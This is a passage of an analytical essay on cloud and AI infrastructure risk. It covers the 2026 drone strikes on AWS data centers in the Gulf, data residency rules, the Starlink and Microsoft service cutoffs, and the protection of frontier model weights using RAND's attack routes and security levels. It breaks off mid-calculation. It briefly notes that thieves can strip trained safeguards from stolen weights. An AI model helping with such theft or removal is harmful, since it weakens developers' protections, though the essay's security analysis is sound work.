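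The strikes immediately affected businesses across the region. Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* lists disruptions at the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and several large Emirati banks. Not every failure has a confirmed cause. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its mobile app after 48 hours but did not say what had gone wrong, according to The National's *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (2026).

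Customers had to decide whether to wait for repairs or move, and AWS's forecasts for Bahrain kept getting worse:

| When (2026) | What AWS expected for Bahrain |
|---|---|
| March 2, noon | Recovery in many hours |
| March 2, late afternoon | Recovery in at least a day |
| March 3, before dawn | A prolonged recovery |
| April 30 | Recovery in several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain |

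For about 18 hours, AWS described the Bahrain failure as a localized power issue, and it first advised customers to use the region's other two zones. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the software company was doing so on March 2. Moving to a neighboring zone was the fastest way to restore service and would have been enough for an ordinary power failure. By that night, AWS was suggesting that customers also consider copying their data out of the region.

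They had about four weeks to do so. Capacity (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain on March 24, after more drone activity nearby. The log kept by MongoDB, a company that runs its customers' databases on AWS, shows that on March 26 customers could no longer change their databases in Bahrain. By April 1, the databases there had stopped working, and MongoDB could not move them or restore backups from them. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) states that no recovery option remained for data that existed only in Bahrain, which included data whose backups were also stored there.

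On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it had permanently lost anything held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS did not say how many customers had not, or how much data they lost. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which republishes AWS's notices, shows that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. AWS promised more news about the UAE in the coming months and about Bahrain in early 2027.

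The damage may also have continued after April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain data center and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed.

### Why the backup zones were not enough

Drones that have crossed the Gulf can easily fly the 100 kilometers or less between a cloud region's availability zones. That distance protects against accidents, which strike one place at a time, but an enemy can attack several zones on the same day.

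Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance a year of a disastrous accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. Suppose there is also a 2% chance a year of a war in which each zone has an even chance of being hit. Two or more zones would be hit in half of such wars, so war adds a 1% chance a year of losing at least two zones, more than thirty times the risk from accidents. Adding more zones nearby would help little, because the same war would threaten all of them.

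AWS's file storage service, S3, spreads files across a region's zones so that they survive the complete loss of any one. A simple way to do this is to split a file into two halves, A and B, and make a third piece, C, that records whether A and B have the same digit at each position. Each zone stores one piece. If the zone with A burns down, B and C together show what A contained. This takes only one and a half times the space of the original file, but nobody can rebuild the file if two zones burn down. AWS's actual scheme is surely more elaborate, but its guarantee also covers the loss of only one zone. According to Pingoru, S3 in the UAE worked normally after the first zone lost power, and its error rate rose when the second one failed.

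The surviving zone also needed enough capacity for every customer's work. If three zones each run at 60% of capacity, two can take over the third's work by running at 90%, but one zone doing the work of all three would need 180%. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, made the same point to Fortune (2026) about the loss of several data centers. After the strikes, AWS limited how many new virtual machines customers could start in the UAE.

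The failure of two zones also disrupted the console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems, so some customers lost their usual way of moving data when they most needed it. AWS prioritized restoring the tools for backup and migration.

A copy in another region avoids all of these problems, and customers are responsible for making one. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for its cloud systems, including $1,000 for storage. Keeping a second copy of the data abroad would add perhaps $1,000 a month, and the firm might need a day or two to restore its systems from it. Running a complete duplicate abroad, ready to take over within minutes, would roughly double the bill, but the cheaper option would have been enough to preserve the data lost in Bahrain.

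### Rules that keep data at home

Data residency rules in the Gulf require banks, hospitals and government bodies to keep certain data within the country. In *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, an analysis for the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, Christian (2026) argues that these rules left some customers with no lawful way to restore their services abroad, so they had to wait out the failure.

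Within about nine days of the first strikes, the UAE's central bank had issued short-term permissions that let banks move some data to foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). No other Gulf state had loosened its rules by then. This difference matters most for Bahrain, where customers had only a few weeks to move data before the AWS region went down. AWS has not explained why some customers there had no copy elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the losses were due to the rules, cost or neglect.

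Data residency rules keep data under the country's own courts and make it harder for a foreign government to demand it, which mainly protects against one kind of theft. They also make the worst-case outage larger, because every lawful copy is within reach of the same war, and this risk is easy to overlook in peacetime.

Ukraine changed its law to permit copies of data abroad a week before the invasion. It was still lucky, because the first storage devices arrived two days into the war and the government's main systems took weeks to move. The UAE relaxed its rules a week after the first strikes, but drones had reached AWS's data centers in the Gulf one day after the war began. A government that waits for war before permitting copies abroad may lose its data before it can copy it.

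Christian expects that governments may have to amend their data residency laws to allow foreign backups. As a compromise, they could let an institution keep an encrypted copy abroad and the key at home, though the key would also need copies in several safe places. The NATO researchers recommend that countries sign agreements with cloud providers and have equipment, licenses and plans for moving data in place before a crisis.

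The UAE's central bank is also building a national alternative. It has launched a "sovereign financial cloud" for banks with the provider Core42. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as a way to build control over data into the banks' systems. Such a cloud could reduce the banks' dependence on foreign companies, but it would not protect their data from another drone attack if all of its sites were in the UAE. A second provider would not protect the data either if both providers' data centers were in the same country.

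### Sharing a building with an army

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Iranian news agency Fars made a similar claim about the Bahrain site, and AWS would not comment on that claim. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), but it isn't known whether the strikes affected any military work.

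If the claims are true, a cloud provider's civilian customers face a risk that economic models of hubs leave out. In those models, a hub attracts attackers because it holds more to steal, but the Gulf data centers seem to have attracted them because of who else used the same company's services. A food delivery service would be an unlikely target on its own. Even strictly separating military and civilian customers might not help, since the enemy would have to know about the separation and believe in it.

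The Gulf strikes may well have been the first on a major commercial cloud provider's data centers. Kahn reports a belief that they were the first deliberate air attack on data centers in any conflict, but Russia had attacked a Ukrainian government data center with missiles four years earlier.

Data centers are hard to protect from the air. Their fences and guards are designed to stop people on the ground, and much of the equipment they need, such as chillers and generators, stands outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that an attacker can take a site offline by destroying some of its chillers. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested that companies that keep building in the Middle East may need missile defenses for their data centers.

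This matters for AI because the Gulf states want to host some of the world's largest AI data centers. Stargate UAE, planned for Abu Dhabi, is a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI inside a five-gigawatt campus. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* reports that the Emirati company G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware summarizes, and the UAE was considering putting data centers underground.

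A remote copy of its data is a bank's main wartime safeguard, but copying data abroad would not replace a destroyed AI cluster. Two terabytes of model weights could travel to another continent in about half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection, so keeping a spare copy is easy, though every copy also gives thieves another target. The cluster itself costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and there may be little idle capacity elsewhere to rent. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing for AI already is. An AI developer's main wartime safeguard is therefore to avoid depending on one very large site within reach of an enemy.

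### Hosting, distance or politics

The two wars offer four situations to compare:

| Where the data was | With a large cloud provider? | In a country under attack? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and local servers in Ukraine | No | Yes | Russia fired on a data center, seized others and wiped networks |
| Ukrainian data moved elsewhere in Europe | Yes | No | The government kept working |
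| Only in Bahrain or one UAE zone | Yes | Yes | AWS could not restore it |
| Copies in AWS regions outside the Gulf | Yes | No | Most customers restarted |

The results follow the third column more closely than the second. Data in a country under attack was in danger whoever owned the machines, and data elsewhere survived. But there is no example of an organization that ran its own servers in a safe country. A ministry running its own machines in a rented room in Vienna would probably have kept its data through the war too.

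A large provider lets customers move quickly because it already has machines running in safe countries, which they can start using within days. PrivatBank would have struggled to buy, ship and install thousands of servers abroad in 45 days. Gulf customers benefited in the same way when they restarted in other regions. This benefit comes from the provider's other data centers, not from the one the customer normally uses.

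Concentration also has a drawback, because one campaign can disrupt more firms when they share data centers, as the Gulf customers did, than when they run their own server rooms. Suppose that a thousand firms each have a server room, that a drone campaign destroys a hundred of the rooms, and that 5% of the firms have no copy elsewhere. About five firms lose their data. If all thousand instead use one cloud region and the campaign destroys it, about fifty lose their data. Fewer firms lose data in the cloud only if cloud customers are less than a tenth as likely to lack a remote copy. Total downtime is equal if cloud customers are running again after two days and a firm with a ruined server room needs twenty. Attacking a hundred server rooms would also take many more drones than attacking three data centers, and few attackers would bother.

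The calculation changes in a war like Ukraine's, where bombardment and occupation threaten a much larger share of the country's buildings. If the war destroyed half of the server rooms, the cloud would need to be only twice as good as they are, both at keeping remote copies and at restarting quickly. Dispersal within a country therefore protects better against a short air campaign than against a long invasion.

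Russia has missiles that can reach many European data centers, so distance alone does not explain why Ukraine's data was safe. Russia has presumably left them alone because most are in NATO countries, and an attack on one could bring the whole alliance into the war. Iran had less reason to hold back because it was already at war with the United States, and the UAE and Bahrain hosted American bases. Ties to the United States may therefore have protected Ukrainian data in Germany or Ireland while making data in Bahrain a target.

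Political protection also covers only some attacks. A border can shield data from bombs, but the data's safety from theft depends on whoever runs the servers. While Russia fired no missiles at the countries hosting Ukraine's data, Microsoft detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organizations in 42 countries outside Ukraine. The attempts succeeded 29% of the time, and about a quarter of the successes led to confirmed data theft. If those rates apply to all 128, the Russians got into about 37 organizations, with confirmed theft from about nine. Microsoft was most worried about government computers on the governments' own premises.

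An owner who moves data abroad also depends on the connection to it. Ukraine had land links to its western neighbors and the satellite service Starlink. The Gulf depends more on undersea cables, 17 of which pass through the Red Sea, according to Kahn. In March 2026, both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were in conflict zones. A Gulf bank that restarted in Europe or Singapore had saved its data, but its customers could still have lost access if the fighting had cut enough cables.

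Comparing Ukrainian agencies could give better evidence on the value of cloud hosting. Some moved to the cloud early, some late and some perhaps never, so a researcher could compare how many days of service and how many records each one lost. The best-run agencies probably moved first, which would make the cloud look more protective than it is. Comparing systems that moved with systems that didn't within the same agency would reduce that problem.

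Comparing AWS's customers with other firms in the Gulf would help show whether concentration caused the outages. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Alibaba also run data centers in the Middle East, and many firms still have their own. If firms with their own servers in Dubai and Manama stayed online through March while AWS's customers went offline, concentration was the cause. If customers of the other providers also stayed online, the more likely cause was AWS's links to the US military, or simply Iran's choice of target.

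Startmag cites a Reuters report that Gulf companies planned to redirect traffic to India and Singapore. Both countries were farther from Iran and outside the war, so it is hard to tell whether distance or politics would make data centers there safer. Evidence from a data center in a neutral country well within an attacker's range would help separate the two. To determine how data residency rules contributed to losses, AWS would have to publish how many customers permanently lost data and how many of them had been forbidden to keep a copy abroad.

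## The power of providers over their customers

Drones cut off the Gulf customers' service, but a provider can also end a service by its own decision or because a government orders it to, which removes the customer's protection without an attack. The provider and the customer both want service restored as soon as possible after an outage, but after a withdrawal the customer goes without it until the provider or government reverses the decision or the customer finds a replacement.

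### Dependence in Ukraine

In a 2025 survey of 21 Ukrainian organizations by NATO CCDCOE, over 85% relied heavily on American suppliers such as Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. The most common worry was vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier is very expensive. Lock-in builds up gradually as a team writes its software around one provider's database, identity system and management tools, which work somewhat differently elsewhere. Several technical experts said that switching would mean rebuilding all of their systems. Many of these choices date from the emergency of 2022, when organizations needed to move fast more than they needed to be able to leave. In 2024, Ukraine's cabinet approved rules against lock-in for state systems.

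Funding is another weak point, because much of the early help was free or subsidized and several organizations did not know whether it would continue after the war.

Most respondents judged data safer abroad, but they were comparing the risk of Russian attacks with the reach of foreign courts. A provider refusing service is a separate risk. They also answered a year before Ukraine's military lost part of its satellite service, so their ranking of the risks may have changed. With 21 organizations, one different answer changes a percentage by almost five points.

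*European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that people often overstate technical lock-in and the danger from the Cloud Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from US companies wherever it is stored. The paper considers dependence and geopolitical exposure more serious. The two views are compatible, because geopolitical exposure determines how likely a customer is to have to leave in a hurry, and lock-in determines how long leaving takes.

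### Starlink and Starshield

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, has produced the longest series of such disputes. Its customers are in much the same position as those of a cloud provider. Averre (2026) points out in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* that the owner of a satellite service keeps control over where, when and how it works. By contrast, an army can drive a tank it has bought whatever the manufacturer thinks.

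In September 2022, Ukraine wanted Starlink coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at first said he had switched coverage off. Musk replied that he had only declined an emergency request to switch it on, because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage already reached Crimea (Snopes, 2023). Musk later added that US sanctions barred service there without special permission. Ukraine could have contested Musk's two explanations in different ways, because the first rests on his own judgment about escalation and the second on a legal duty.

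Three people told Reuters that, in a separate episode that autumn, Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut existing Starlink coverage over part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive (Mishchenko, 2025, *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022*). Reuters attributed the order to fear that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim lost their guidance (Semafor, 2025, *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive*). Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in Daily Asian Age (2025). Musk had publicly denied ever doing such a thing, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

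The same control also helped Ukraine. In early 2026, SpaceX stopped ordinary Starlink terminals from working above a certain speed, because Russian units were mounting them on drones to hit moving targets on a Ukrainian supply road. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukraine's terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. Ukraine's defense ministry also drew up a list of approved terminals, which it updated daily. Terminals on the list worked, and SpaceX's network blocked the Russian ones, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's Ukrainian-language report *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*.

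On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones on Starshield began losing their connections above 160 kilometers an hour. The threshold dropped to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later. The United States was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian refineries.

Accounts of who gave the order contradict one another. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026), and a senior Ukrainian official said that Washington had told Kyiv the same. A senior US official denied only that the president had made such a request. Sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration had any part in it (Meduza, *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House*, 2026). Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls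 Starshield, so the military or the president decides any limits. But the Wall Street Journal reported on October 20 that Musk had ordered the slowdown (Reuters, *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*, 2026), and CBS News' own sources gave a similar account (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

In November, Ukraine and SpaceX disagreed about whether there was a restriction. President Zelensky announced that speeds had been systematically capped at 161 kilometers an hour along the whole front for several days. A SpaceX official replied, "This is false," and said that nothing had changed (Altman 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola 2026, *100% of Starshield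 missions were failing by day three*), and others suspected that the restriction was meant as pressure over the peace talks. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, heard from a front-line unit that its strike drones had to fly slower and that the Russians were shooting down more of them, but he thought it was too early to judge the effect on the fighting. By December 2, Musk was saying that he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said that SpaceX had cited a technical issue. NATO could not tell who was responsible (Vivdych 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*).

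A speed cap can do great harm, and it is harder to prove than a shutdown. Some of Russia's jet-powered drones fly at up to 600 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a drone covers 100 kilometers in ten minutes, while an interceptor held to 161 kilometers an hour covers 27. The customer sees only that connections fail. Without SpaceX's records, Ukraine cannot tell whether a failure is a fault or a deliberate choice, just as the State Department could not have caught the 2023 email theft without Microsoft's logs.

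Replacing the service will take years. OneWeb, the only other large network available in Europe, has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals cost up to $10,000, and even its portable military version weighs about nine kilograms. The EU's planned network, IRIS², is not due to launch its first satellites until 2029. Ukraine and a Danish company have launched the first test satellite of a Ukrainian network, and Finland's ICEYE and Nokia are exploring another with Ukraine's defense ministry. The Ukrainian satellite was launched on a SpaceX rocket, and OneWeb has booked SpaceX to launch its replacement satellites. Averre's examples show that a customer can stop depending on a supplier for one service and still depend on it for another.

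### Microsoft and three of its customers

In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit such use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president announced that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). GeekWire notes that Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Israeli officials told reporters that the decision did no operational damage, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article. The case suggests that losing a provider does little harm to a customer that has seven weeks' warning and can move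 elsewhere.

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but maintained that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, since one official can lose an account while the employer's contract continues. In October, the German press reported that the court was nevertheless replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company the German government owns.

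In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and messaging for Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds just under half the shares, because the EU had placed it under sanctions days earlier. Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed these sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, complaining that Microsoft had acted unilaterally and cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff and said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission.

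Governments were behind two of these three cases, so using a different provider might not have prevented them. Another American company would have been under the same pressure over Khan's account, and any company with a large European business would have had to decide what to do about Nayara's.

### Providers as a checkpoint

Some researchers want governments to make more use of providers' power to refuse service. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors argue that companies that rent out AI computing should act as intermediary regulators, much as banks do when they watch for money laundering. Providers would protect the models and data they host, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify that customers follow the rules, and refuse service to those who break them.

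Large-scale training is conspicuous enough that a cloud provider can notice it without reading the customer's data. A developer who rents 10,000 chips for 60 days uses 14.4 million chip-hours. Unlike chips running a shop's website, these are almost constantly busy and exchange a lot of data with one another. The developer could try to hide this by splitting the work among a hundred accounts at several companies, but training slows down badly when the chips are far apart. Providers would still have to share records to catch such attempts.

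Hacking takes much less computing than training a powerful model. The group that used Claude against about 30 organizations in 2025 needed only accounts on a hosted model, and counting chip-hours would not have singled it out. An attacker with a downloaded model may not need a provider. Provider checks on computing use therefore do more to control who trains the most powerful models than to stop individual attacks.

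Privacy also limits what a provider can check. In the Israeli case, Microsoft learned about the misuse from the Guardian. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports that Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers. To discover such misuse alone, a provider would have to look at its customers' data much more closely, and honest customers have good reasons not to want that.

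The Starlink list shows that a checkpoint can work when the provider knows who its legitimate customers are. But a newly delivered Ukrainian terminal might wait up to a day for the next update, and a unit whose terminal was missing from the list would lose its connection just as the Russians did. Rules that guarantee notice and an appeal would protect customers from such mistakes, but they would also warn attackers. One compromise is to require notice by default and allow immediate cutoffs only during an attack in progress, with a review afterward by someone other than the provider.

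### European rules on concentration

Europe has the most reason to worry about American providers. Three out of four of its listed companies depend on American cloud services, according to a figure the NATO researchers cite from Proton, a Swiss company that sells an alternative.

The EU's strictest rules cover finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to have exit plans for those that support critical functions. European supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly, which includes inspecting them and recommending changes. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A supplier that refuses an inspection or withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily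 worldwide revenue for at most six months, a maximum of about half a percent of annual revenue. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

This gives supervisors a view of outages and security that individual banks never had. It does less to protect banks if a provider withdraws its service. Contracts must provide for notice and a transition period, but an American provider under a US sanctions order would probably obey the order over the contract. The law also does not limit how many banks may use the same provider.

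The Data Act addresses lock-in across the whole economy. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have had a right to switch with no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a 30-day transition, and from January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The law removes fees and contractual obstacles, but a team that has built its software around one provider's database would still have to rewrite it to switch.

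Sovereignty rules, which would favor providers beyond the reach of foreign governments, have moved more slowly. Early drafts of an EU security certificate for cloud services reserved the highest grade for companies immune from non-European law, but a 2024 draft dropped that condition after several member states objected. In October 2025, the European Commission published a framework for scoring how sovereign a cloud service is and attached it to a €180 million tender for its own computing. That April, it had also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act meant to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Such a law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which usually takes well over a year, so in late 2026 the rules that bind providers across the EU are still mostly those on resilience and switching.

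### The price of independence

A European provider may be safe from an American sanctions order but worse at stopping intruders, because it has a smaller security team and sees fewer attacks. There is little evidence of how much worse, since nobody publishes comparable breach rates for European and American providers. Large providers can also have poor security, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings on Microsoft showed. Physical resilience also varies. In 2021, a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data center of OVHcloud, one of Europe's largest providers, and some customers without backups permanently lost their data.

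An invented example shows what a European ministry would have to weigh. Suppose that in any year a large American provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach affecting the ministry, and a smaller European one has a 3% chance. Each provider also has a 0.5% chance of dropping the ministry for its own reasons, and there is a 1% chance that the US government makes all American providers drop it. These events are independent.

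| Arrangement | Chance of losing all service through withdrawal | Chance of a breach at one or more providers |
|---|---|---|
| One American provider | 1.5% | 1% |
| Two American providers | 1.0% | 2% |
| One European provider | 0.5% | 3% |
| One American and one European | Under 0.01% | 4% |

Adding a second American provider removes only a third of the withdrawal risk, because one order can stop both. Moving entirely to the European provider cuts the withdrawal risk by one percentage point but adds two points of breach risk, so it is worthwhile only if a withdrawal would do at least twice as much harm as a breach. That is plausible for an army's communications in wartime, but much less so for a town's library catalog. The mixed arrangement nearly eliminates the risk of total loss, but it has the most places from which an attacker could steal data.

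Encryption can reduce that drawback. Jarnecki's *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* recommends that governments use several clouds, require systems to work with one another, and encrypt data before sending it to a provider. If the ministry runs its services with the American company and stores only an encrypted backup with the European one, holding the key itself, a thief who breaks into the European company gets nothing readable. If the American company withdrew its service, the ministry could decrypt the backup and restart in perhaps a few days, but only if its staff had practiced. Encryption alone doesn't protect against withdrawal, because the key is useless without access to the data.

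Licensing is another way to combine local control with a large company's engineering. In France, Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud services from its own data centers, and S3NS, which belongs to Thales, does the same with Google's. An American order could stop the updates to these services, but it would not immediately stop the machines, which the French companies own and run. Attackers now often exploit flaws within days of a patch, or before it. The French operator would therefore have weeks, perhaps months, before its systems became as vulnerable as any unmaintained server, which is long enough for a customer with a tested exit plan to move elsewhere in an orderly way.

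## Protecting the weights of frontier models

The theft of model weights cannot be repaired, because the developer cannot patch the thief's copy. By contrast, a customer who loses one provider can rebuild at another, and a provider whose signing key is stolen can issue a new one, as Microsoft did in 2023.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) to run a model. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work it out from the weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can remove the safeguards the developer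 trained into the model.

Every site that runs a model holds all of its weights, so a single successful breach is close to the worst case. A bank, by contrast, can divide its records among three sites, which limits a theft at any one of them to a third of the records.

The damage from stolen weights shrinks with time because rivals catch up. The House chairs say an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits within about five months. Guarding weights may preserve a lead of only a few months, but defenders can repair a lot of software in that time.

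### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The last column below is an inference about what changes when a developer rents from a large cloud provider, which RAND did not assess.

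| Category | Example | Effect of renting from a large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting software that nobody updated | Helps, in the layers the provider patches |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Little change |
| Attacks on the login system | A flaw in how the system checks identities | Probably fewer flaws, but all tenants share them |
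| Ways around the main defenses | A second, less secure copy | Worse if renting multiplies the copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Little change |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Reading signals that equipment gives off | Depends on the building |
| Physical entry | Armed break-in or military takeover | Better guards, but no defense against an army |
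| Supply chain | Compromising a vendor | The provider becomes one of the vendors |
| People | Bribery or extortion | The provider's staff become targets too |

RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack route would be for five kinds of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defenses. RAND then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of the leading states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the first three kinds of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two kinds of state operation.

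The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers and disagreed about strong ones. They differed most over side channels, which reveal secrets through things like a machine's emissions, and over how easily states can obtain large numbers of flaws that nobody else knows about. The levels are therefore least certain at the top, where they matter most for frontier models. RAND suspects its estimates there are too low, because many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Each score describes one operation, so the total risk to a developer that many states target is higher than any single score.

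### How well the leading developers protect their weights

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 on RAND's scale and moving to SL3, that a few were starting on SL4, and that some were far behind. Some researchers still had weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3, which should disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not attackers with greater resources. Both are outsiders' judgments, because the companies do not publish audits against the scale.

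The companies' own policies are consistent with this picture. Google DeepMind recommends protection at about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, and reserves SL4 for models that could take over most AI research from people. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the companies, objects that these are only recommendations, with no details and no way for outsiders to check them. Anthropic says it has implemented a standard that should protect its weights from most attackers, but the few who can defeat such a standard are the ones a developer should worry about most.

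Nobody has publicly claimed to meet SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of it and predicts that AI will automate AI research before developers reach it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report with a conclusion at least as bleak.

These estimates concern developers, and there is no comparable public estimate for their cloud hosts. A certificate for ordinary business security does not show whether a provider could protect one customer's weights from a determined state. The standards for measuring such protection are also still being developed. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on a proposed standard for SL5. A rating of "roughly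 SL3" will remain an informed guess until auditors have precise criteria to check.

Higher security levels are expensive, and no company is obliged to reach them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect self-regulation to produce uneven security. They consider the strongest option to be a law with inspections, government-run test attacks and the power to suspend operations, though it would also burden industry the most. Central hosting would make such a law easier to enforce, because inspecting a few providers' data centers would cover several developers, but those inspections would not cover the developers' own offices and laptops.

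### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a leading hosted model. RAND counts one certain case and one arguable one in which one of the most capable models of its time escaped its developer's control. Both leaks involved copies held outside the developer. In 2023, weights that Meta had shared with approved researchers appeared online. In early 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

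Other breaches have come close to the weights, but no one has reported that the weights were taken. Unauthorized people gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such access, like a stolen API key, lets someone use a model but does not give them a copy. According to Thiergart, a Google engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design.

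The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen a model would gain by keeping quiet. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that some state has stolen a frontier model at 20%, and the chance that the public would have learned of such a theft at 30%. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 15% (0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8)).

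### Which providers hold the weights

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, while Google, Meta and xAI mostly run their models in their own corporate group's data centers. Anthropic's Claude models have been available on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure since November 2025 (Jang, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*). Together, the three largest cloud providers therefore host most of the leading American models.

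A developer may use one cloud provider for experiments and another for serving customers, so a contract to rent chips does not show that a full set of weights is on them. Developers do not publish a list of sites that hold their best models. But a service used around the world normally runs in many places, and each needs the whole model. Jang points out that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or site that holds them. A developer who adds a fourth provider for reliability should therefore worry less about that provider's average security than about whether it is less secure than the other three.

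### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose that each year, each site has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen and a 5% chance of being destroyed, and that all these events are independent. With n sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that every copy is destroyed is 0.05ⁿ.

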